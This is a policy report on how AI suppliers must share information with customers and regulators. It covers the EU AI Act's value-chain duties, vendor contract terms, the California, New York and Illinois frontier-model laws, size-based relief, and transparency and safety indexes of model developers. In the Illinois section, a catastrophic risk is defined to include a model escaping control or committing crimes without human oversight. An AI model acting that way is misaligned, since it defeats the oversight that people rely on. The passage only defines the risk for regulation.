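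For the bias question, the gap may be narrower than they suggest, because outcomes matter most to applicants and the company can measure them. In the scenario that Punzi and colleagues use, the software relies on the model without further training, so their checklist applies the Act's data-quality questions to the test data, which the downstream provider chooses and controls. The gap is wider for questions the company can't answer by examining outputs, such as what the developer did to find and correct skewed training data. It is also wider for small companies. A bank can afford to assemble test CVs in several languages and retest after every update, but a company of 20 people may have one person to do this.

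Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data, which EU law restricts. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the original exception covered only high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of any AI system or model process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Model developers can therefore now use the exception too, under safeguards. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias in models and systems that are not high-risk, so their developers may still choose not to test for it.

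### How far the duties should reach

Schnurr, whose paper had support or input from Microsoft and other technology companies, describes the risks of requiring suppliers to share more evidence with downstream companies that lack it. It is unclear exactly how much a supplier would have to share under Article 25(4). Suppliers that find the duty too uncertain or too heavy may stop offering their products for high-risk uses. Hospitals and other users in fields where AI could do the most good would then have fewer products to choose from, and perhaps worse ones.

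The paper works through three scenarios to show how quickly the written agreements become impractical:

- A company builds a high-risk system on a general assistant, which in turn runs on another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot is an example of such an assistant. The company deals with the assistant's provider, which may itself lack full information about the model.
- A company rents a model through a cloud service, trains it further on data from a specialist supplier and connects it to sources that change daily. It may have no contract with anyone but the cloud service.
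- A company uses a group of AI agents, each with its own model, which call on outside services as they work. A written agreement with each of these services is hardly feasible.

Schnurr compares two ways of moving information through these chains. The provider of the high-risk system could make an agreement with every supplier, however remote, or each company could deal only with its direct partners and pass on what it learns. On its face, Article 25(4) favours the direct agreements. Schnurr prefers passing information along the chain, because a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of. Schnurr recommends that the duty bind only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.

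This would be easier to carry out, but it has a drawback in the CV-ranking example, which resembles the cloud scenario. The 20-person company's contract is with the cloud service, so the cloud service, not the model developer, would owe it information under Article 25(4). The cloud service would have to obtain the developer's test results under its own contract with the developer. The article barely covers such contracts, as Schnurr acknowledges. If that contract doesn't provide for such requests, the 20-person company would again have to rely on Article 53.

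Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Such an exclusion would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted the use, for instance because it marketed its product for that purpose. The Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to datalawgy's summary in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't escape the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it promotes such uses through its positioning or examples.

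An opt-out could lead to the same withdrawals that the paper warns a heavy duty might cause. If a short declaration is enough to avoid the duty, more suppliers may make one, and the 20-person company could lose its model. Which effect is larger depends on how much suppliers earn from high-risk uses, but the paper gives no figures and no example of a supplier that has already withdrawn. Withdrawal is plausible for a web search service that earns almost nothing from recruitment, but less so for a large model developer that has employers and banks as important customers.

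The arguments for secrecy are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A full description of the training data and methods would help a competitor, and a list of unfixed security weaknesses would help an attacker. Schnurr adds that suppliers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. But a table showing how a model's scores differ between groups reveals little about how to build the model and no obvious way to attack it. The table might embarrass the developer without exposing a trade secret.

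Answering requests can also take a lot of work, especially for a supplier with many customers. Schnurr would limit requests to what the provider needs for a specific obligation and can't reasonably find out by itself, and would allow more questions about parts that strongly affect the risk. In the example, the provider could ask many more questions about the model than about the service that stores the CVs. When thousands of customers have the same question, publishing the answer once takes the least work, so the burden of individual requests is partly an argument for more public disclosure.

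For each of the main high-risk requirements, the paper proposes what a supplier might share. On risk management, the supplier would say which risks to health, safety or fundamental rights it had identified, what it had done about them and how far it had tested. On data, it would describe the content and quality checks and, "where available", any known gaps and the results of bias assessments. On performance, it would report average results, how much they vary between contexts and what might make them worse. These proposals are much closer than Annex XII to what the 20-person company needs, but "where available" again leaves out tests the supplier never ran.

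Schnurr proposes that suppliers send some of this information unprompted. A customer can't ask about an update it doesn't know about, so the supplier should announce changes, new weaknesses, and incidents in other products that use the same part. The customer should ask about issues specific to its own use, such as a strange pattern in the scores of Italian applicants. Information should also go back up the supply chain, because the bank may be the first to notice a fault that affects every product built on the model.

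The most sensitive information would go to an authority or a trusted third party, which would check it for the customer. This could solve the problem of the regulator knowing more than the customer, if the regulator could confirm that the developer's evidence was adequate without revealing it. But Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either arrangement, because it requires suppliers to give the information to the provider of the high-risk system. The supplier and customer could arrange the third-party check by contract. Sending the information to an authority instead of the customer would change whom the supplier owes it to, and would need at least official guidance.

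### The missing guidance

To address some of these difficulties, the Act lets the AI Office recommend model terms for contracts under Article 25(4), which any company can use for free. The AI Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. The Commission has also promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among planned documents. The Future of Privacy Forum's summer 2026 overview doesn't include them among the guidelines already issued or those due in 2027 under the amendments.

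Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the code of practice instead, but signing the code doesn't bring the same presumption.

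The delay is worst for the smaller party to a contract. Without model terms, each pair of companies has to decide what "necessary" information means, and the company with more lawyers will usually write the first draft. The 20-person company has to finish its file by December 2027 whether or not the guidance is out, while a large cloud company can wait for it.

### Contracts and public purchasing

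In principle, customers could obtain by contract what the law doesn't yet give them. During the negotiations on the Act, some people argued that this would make duties on model developers unnecessary, because small companies that had to meet safety standards would buy only from developers that gave them enough information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested this argument against the standard terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI and opposed placing the Act's duties only on companies at the end of the supply chain.

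All five developers provided their services "as is", with any faults included, disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. The institute's table shows that four of them capped their remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Some terms also moved risk towards the customer. Anthropic's went furthest, requiring businesses that used its models through its programming interface to compensate it for nearly any claim connected with that use, even if they had kept to the terms. The institute looked at standard terms. A large bank may well have negotiated better ones, but a company of 20 people would have had to accept them.

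OpenAI changed its terms on copyright in November 2023, and Anthropic did the same a month later. Both promised to defend business customers against infringement claims over what the models produce, and to pay the resulting costs. Developers can evidently offer guarantees when customers want them badly enough. But copyright is an easier risk to take on, because the developer chose the training data and a court decides whether there was an infringement. The promises don't cover biased scores, which depend partly on the customer's own prompts and software.

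Private groups have tried to fill the gap left by the AI Office. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers, offers sample clauses in its *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), including one on third parties that supply a provider and others on when a customer may suspend or end the contract. Sample clauses save a small company legal fees but don't give it any power to make a developer sign them.

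Public bodies have more bargaining power as customers. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) turn the Act's requirements into terms that a city or public hospital can put into a contract with its supplier, and a shorter version covers systems that are not high-risk. Public buyers can use the clauses now, without waiting for December 2027. The clauses are voluntary and, according to a disclaimer, do not represent the Commission's official position. They bind the company that sells to the public body, and that company then has to get the information from its own suppliers.

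In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells commented on an earlier version of the clauses and warned against assuming that they would by themselves make AI trustworthy, transparent and accountable. A clause's usefulness depends on how well the buyer can judge what it receives. For example, a city without technical staff can require a bias report and not notice that the test covered the wrong language.

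The US federal government has begun to require documents from suppliers of language models. A December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, requires agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report problem outputs. Agencies can ask for more if needed, such as information about training, evaluations and other companies' changes to the model. The memo implements a July 2025 presidential order on "unbiased" AI, meaning AI that is truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier could meet the memo's minimum without disclosing whether its model scores men's and women's CVs alike.

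Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk system to tell deployers how it evaluated the system's performance and the mitigation of discrimination before offering it. The developer must also summarize the training data and describe the system's known limits and the uses to avoid, though it may withhold trade secrets and information that would create a security risk. In the example, the 20-person company would be the developer, so the law would give the bank a clearer right to the bias results than Article 13 does, but it would not necessarily help the company get anything from the maker of the model. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to word such a duty than as a guide to what suppliers in Colorado must tell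 their customers today.

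## Legal analysis of which suppliers are covered, by size

Legislators mainly use four measures to decide which AI suppliers must disclose information: the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, its number of staff, and what customers use the system for. A company can have many duties because of one measure and none because of another. For example, the 20-person recruitment company has many duties under the EU AI Act, but none under the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

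### Computing used in training

These laws count computing in operations, single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

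6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

This model is small by current standards, but it passes the lower of the EU's two thresholds. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, however much computing its training took. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for authorities and downstream providers, and publish a summary of the training data.

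The second threshold is a hundred times higher. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change this number. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, although it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because a great many businesses use it.

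Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model counts as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A firm that trains a large model further on 50,000 CVs uses far less than that, so it doesn't take on the developer's duties.

The three American states set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 800 times what the small model in the example needed. A developer can calculate how many operations its model used before release, without anyone having to judge what the model can do. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that legislators be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. A separate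 bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that this might require further legislation.

### Revenue and the three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 divide developers into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and most of the duties apply only to these developers. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory controlled by a large company is in the upper tier.

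New York's original act used a different rule. It covered models that had required more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. The change from costs to revenue helps laboratories that have spent heavily on training but sold little, because they are now in the lower tier.

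A company in the lower tier must still publish a transparency report when it releases a model. In Illinois the report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but no test results. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework for identifying and managing these risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A developer can put the required information in its system card instead of a separate report.

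| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
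| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's fines were ten times higher before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois fines only large developers for failing to publish or report, and private individuals can't sue under the Illinois act. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue must publish a transparency report under that act but faces no fine under it for failing to do so.

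Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly audit as the main way Illinois goes further than the other two states. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of what the developer has published, reports any material departures from the law, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, from which it can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

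The audit tests whether the developer has followed its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set its own risk thresholds, so a developer with lenient thresholds can pass easily. Outsiders can at least read the framework and see how demanding it is.

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of a growing patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the developers covered operate in all three. For disclosure, the second view seems more accurate, because the three states use the same tiers and a customer in Texas can read an audit report that a developer has published for Illinois.

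But that customer would learn little about hiring. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Ranking women below equally qualified men would not meet this definition, even if a model did so in a million job applications.

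### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried for a year to limit state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. In December 2025 a presidential order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a framework calling for a light national standard. That July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such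 as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed each of these steps, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Congress does have that power. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still regulate deployers and set conditions for their own purchases. On 19 November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that federal law set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in force. The Illinois audit requirement would then probably survive, though that depends on who decides which laws are more protective. Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January,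 which improves the chances of this version.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same problem. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by then, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Illinois lets developers comply by following a state-approved federal law instead, if its audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's own, but no federal law yet qualifies.

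### Staff numbers and relief in the EU

The EU uses staff numbers to lighten companies' duties, but not to remove them. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The 2026 amendments extended several kinds of relief to small mid-caps. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes these as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The EU reasoned that companies that outgrow the SME class face similar paperwork problems to SMEs and shouldn't suddenly become subject to the rules for large enterprises.

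The main relief lets an SME or small mid-cap simplify the technical documentation of its high-risk systems by using a form that the Commission has to design. The form must cover the same subjects as the full file, and outside certification bodies must accept it. The acceptance rule helps a small maker of medical devices more than the recruitment company, which carries out its own conformity assessment. Under the amendments, a provider's quality management should also be proportionate to its size, but it must still be rigorous enough for the provider's systems to comply.

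Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists two further benefits for small mid-caps: priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) and lower caps on fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a smaller one. The recruitment company, with turnover of €3 million, would risk a fine of at most €90,000, and a small mid-cap with turnover of €150 million would risk at most €4.5 million.

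Small developers of general-purpose models get less help. The simplified form is for high-risk systems. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small model developers to comply, but Article 53 gives them the same list of items as larger developers. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the separate fines for model developers had no lower cap for small firms. A developer with revenue of €8 million faced the same €15 million maximum as one with €400 million. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), and it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

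None of this relief changes the instructions for use that a small provider owes its customers, so the bank is entitled to the same accuracy figures and warnings whatever the provider's size.

### Four invented suppliers

The table applies the EU AI Act and the three state laws to four companies that sell in both markets. It leaves out other laws, such as privacy and discrimination laws. The small developer sells access to its model but doesn't release the model openly. The EU's high-risk duties for recruitment software start on 2 December 2027.

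| Supplier | Must publish | Must give customers | Must file with authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer:** 3,000 staff, €5 billion revenue, model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations | EU: training-data summary. US: risk framework and transparency reports with risk assessments; from 2028, the redacted Illinois audit report | EU: model documentation for downstream providers. US: nothing | EU: notice of a systemic-risk model, serious incidents, technical file on request. US: safety incidents, summaries of internal-use risks, yearly Illinois disclosure statement |
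| **Small model developer:** 40 staff, €8 million revenue, model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ operations | EU: training-data summary. US: nothing | EU: model documentation for downstream providers. US: nothing | EU: technical file on request. US: nothing |
| **Recruitment company:** 20 staff, €3 million revenue, no model of its own | EU: entry in a public database of high-risk systems, including the instructions for use. US: nothing | EU: instructions for use. US: nothing | EU: serious incidents, and the technical file on request, which may be in simplified form. US: nothing |
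| **Large software firm:** 30,000 staff, €9 billion revenue, resells the frontier developer's model in an office assistant | Nothing | EU: information and help for a customer that turns the assistant into a high-risk system, unless the firm has ruled this out. US: nothing | Nothing |

The software firm is the largest company in the table but has the fewest duties. Its revenue is far above $500 million, but that threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models. In the EU, the firm mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. If it advertised the assistant for ranking job applicants, it would have the same duties as the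 recruitment company, but it couldn't use the simplified form and wouldn't qualify for the lower fines.

The small model developer must give its European customers much the same documents as the frontier developer does, but the three state laws do not require it to give American customers anything. The recruitment company, which now discloses only in private, will have to include its instructions for use in its entry in the EU database. Anyone will then be able to read the product's accuracy figures and known risks, although the company wrote the instructions for its customers.

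### For and against exempting small suppliers

The main argument for exempting small suppliers is that the fixed cost of audits and technical files burdens them most and might drive some out of the market, leaving buyers with fewer products and strengthening the large firms. The argument is especially strong for duties that only a large organisation can sensibly carry out, such as the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that Illinois expects from large frontier developers.

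But the harm a product can do depends on what it decides and for how many people, whatever the size of the company that wrote it. In the bias test described earlier, men's CVs made the shortlist five percentage points more often than identical CVs with women's names. If the recruitment company's customers scored 40,000 applicants a year and half of them were women, the same gap would keep about 1,000 women a year off shortlists. A company of 15 people can also sell software that decides which patients a hospital treats first.

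An exemption might not help small firms much. A bank that is accountable for its hiring will want evidence from its supplier, and if the law requires that evidence only from large suppliers, the bank may buy from one of them instead. Exemptions also give large groups a reason to sell risky products through small subsidiaries. Illinois makes this harder by counting affiliates' revenue, and the EU does so by taking parent companies and subsidiaries into account in its size classes.

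Rules based on use cover the recruitment company because they don't depend on its size or on who trained the model. A computing threshold would have to be extremely low to do the same, and still wouldn't cover a supplier that trains no models. But use-based rules are poorly suited to the dangers that the state laws address. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intended, and waiting until someone uses it that way would be too late. The two kinds of rule therefore suit different risks, and the EU applies both.

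The EU's treatment of small providers of high-risk AI systems is a reasonable compromise in principle, since it shortens the documentation they prepare for the authorities without lowering the standard for the product. How much this saves them depends on the form, and most of the expense may come from testing, which a shorter form doesn't reduce.

Use-based disclosure requirements have weakened in the United States. Broadband Breakfast reports that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

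Use-based rules are also harder to enforce. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a regulator could probably name most of them. Far more firms supply recruitment software, many of them obscure, and some may not realise that the law covers them. The EU's database will help regulators find those that register, but regulators will have to look for the rest themselves.

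## Scores of what model developers publish

The laws described so far let model developers decide most of what they publish about safety. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much developers publish by checking public documents against a fixed list of questions. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run one such project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 questions, and the average score was 41.

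### How the scoring works

Each question, or indicator, concerns one piece of information, such as the size of the training data or the results of risk tests. A developer gets a point if it has published the information in enough detail, and otherwise gets none. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. All indicators count equally, so a developer earns as much for naming the company that supplies its computing as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

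The researchers asked 23 developers to answer the questions for their flagship model, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched websites, model cards and papers and wrote the answers. Two people independently scored each answer and agreed 89% of the time. All 13 developers then saw their draft scores and could object, point to documents or disclose something new. Their responses raised the average score by nearly ten points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells language models to businesses, by 19.

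A developer's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts in. The seven that answered for themselves averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. Since the answers become public, a developer can earn points for facts it had never published. But the developers that didn't take part also seem less open in general. Six of the indicators depend on things that are public by nature, such as open weights or terms of use, which the researchers would have found without help. On these, the developers that took part averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

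Public information is also easy to miss. The researchers had an AI agent search for the same facts about the six developers. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found information that the human experts had missed, and for an average of eight it missed information that they had found. The 20-person recruitment company, looking up its supplier's model between other tasks, would probably miss more than the agent or the experts did.

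Some scoring rules are generous. A developer that lacks a piece of information can still get the point if it says so and names the company that has it. For example, a developer that rents its computing power may not know how much energy training used. This is fair to the developer, but the reader gets the name of another company instead of the energy figure.

### Thirteen developers

In the table, "established" companies are those with large businesses besides AI models, and the start-ups depend almost entirely on their models. Anyone can download a model with open weights. Wan and colleagues classified customers by checking whether a developer offers a consumer app, an interface for businesses that build on its model, or both.

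| Developer | Score | Kind of company | Model weights | Customers | Wrote its own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Established | Open | Businesses | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Start-up | Closed | Businesses | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Start-up | Open | Businesses | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Start-up | Closed | Both | No |
| Google | 41 | Established | Closed | Both | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | Established | Closed | Businesses | Yes |
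| OpenAI | 35 | Start-up | Closed | Both | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Start-up | Open | Both | No |
| Meta | 31 | Established | Open | Consumers | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Established | Open | Both | No |
| Mistral | 18 | Start-up | Closed | Both | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Start-up | Closed | Consumers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Established | Closed | Both | No |

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and disclosed six things that no other developer did. Nearly all its answers follow the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out, which suggests it took the exercise seriously. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but according to the paper these did not affect the scores.

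Developers disclose most about the rules and safeguards for using their models. They earned 75% of the available points for safeguards that customers can apply and 69% for acceptable use policies, but only 32% for information about risks, 26% for computing and 15% for the properties of the training data. Nine of the 13 developers listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM also published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. But every developer except Midjourney published tests of what its model can do. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on ability help to sell a model, whereas results on risk could be used against the developer in court.

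If the recruitment company were choosing among these developers, it would get terms of use and a log of model changes from all 13. But six of them, including Amazon and Meta, don't explain how they number and retire versions, so the company would find it harder to know when to rerun the bias tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so the company couldn't tell how much a good score on a published test was due to the answers being in the training data.

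### The fall since 2024

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and the university's AI institute announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The drop may reflect greater secrecy among developers, but the researchers also rewrote most of the questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators are unchanged, while 36 were altered and 55 are new. Some are stricter. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A developer that published the same documents in both years could easily have lost points.

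The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged a little over 60. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55 to 49, so about two thirds of the overall drop came from the change of companies. The remaining six points are hard to interpret because of the new questions and because Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports.

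The average for these nine also combines very different changes. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Individual facts that developers used to disclose provide better evidence of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this in 2025. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but none for Llama 4. Developers have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

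The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which have since had several successors. The researchers finished it before California's law took effect and before the European Commission could fine model developers. Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise in later editions because the EU requires training-data summaries.

### Size, openness and type of customer

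The next table compares the average final scores of different groups of the 13 developers. IBM is in the first group in every row, so the last column shows how much each comparison depends on IBM.

| First group and second group | First group | Second group | First group without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established companies (6) and start-ups (7) | 41.0 | 40.4 | 30.2 |
| Open weights (5) and closed weights (8) | 50.0 | 34.9 | 38.8 |
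| Only business customers (4) and all others (9) | 68.0 | 28.6 | 59.0 |
| Signed the EU's code of practice, in whole or part (8) and did not sign (5) | 45.0 | 33.8 | 37.9 |
| Wrote their own report (7) and did not (6) | 54.1 | 25.0 | 47.3 |

Established companies and start-ups score almost the same when xAI is included. Wan and colleagues report a lead of 46.4 to 35.6 for established companies, but the 46.4 excludes xAI, which they list as established because it now includes the social network X. Neither comparison is much evidence about the effect of size, because the start-ups include OpenAI, which was the most valuable private company in the world when the index came out.

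Developers of open models score higher on average, mainly because they disclose more about data and computing. But the difference comes almost entirely from two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell only to businesses. Among the nine developers that serve consumers, the three with open models average 29.7 and the six with closed models average 28.0. Releasing a model's weights evidently doesn't lead a company to explain how it made the model.

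The largest gap by far is between developers that sell only to businesses and the rest. Only this gap and the one for report writing stay large when IBM is excluded. The obvious explanation is that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks more questions than a consumer would. IBM advertises its models on this basis. If customer type had no effect on scores, the chance of three of the four business-only developers taking the top three places would be 4 in 286, or about 1.4%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers compared the companies in several ways and one comparison was bound to stand out.

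All four developers also wrote their own reports, which could explain part of their lead, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did too and averaged only 36.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs may be more open because they sell to businesses, or because they have fewer secrets that a rival would want. Amazon is slight evidence for the second explanation, because it sells to businesses but scored only 39. IBM put the cost of building its model at $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million, which is very little for a leading model. The developers whose models probably needed the most computing disclosed the least about it. Google told the researchers that such figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as its reason for not disclosing information on 27 indicators. These reasons fit the economic models in which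 harm from competitors is the main disadvantage of disclosure.

Thirteen cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they aren't a random sample. The researchers chose prominent developers, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. If these three would have scored poorly, the index overstates how open very large companies are. The 13 cases do show that a small developer can disclose a lot. Writer and AI21 Labs had far less money than Google or Meta and scored roughly twice as high, so a lack of staff can't be the only reason others disclose less.

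### Grades for safety

About a fifth of the 100 indicators in the Stanford index concern risks and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety in more depth, with 37 indicators in six areas for nine developers of highly capable models. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is the average across the areas, on a scale up to 4.3.

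| Developer | Overall score | Information sharing | Current harms | Answered the survey | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | B- | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | C | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | C | Yes | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | C- | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | C- | No | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No | 14 |
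| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- | No | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F | No | 18 |

The two indexes rank the eight developers they share in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). DeepSeek moves the most, from fourth of the eight to seventh. It discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models but has no published safety framework. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Their answers were part of the evidence, and answering was also an indicator, so a company's effort affects its score in this index as well.

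For the overall score, the experts considered military work, incidents involving the products, and company structure as well as disclosure. Even the information-sharing grade partly reflects a company's views, because one of its ten indicators is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A reader who disagrees with the Future of Life Institute's campaigns might weigh these indicators differently.

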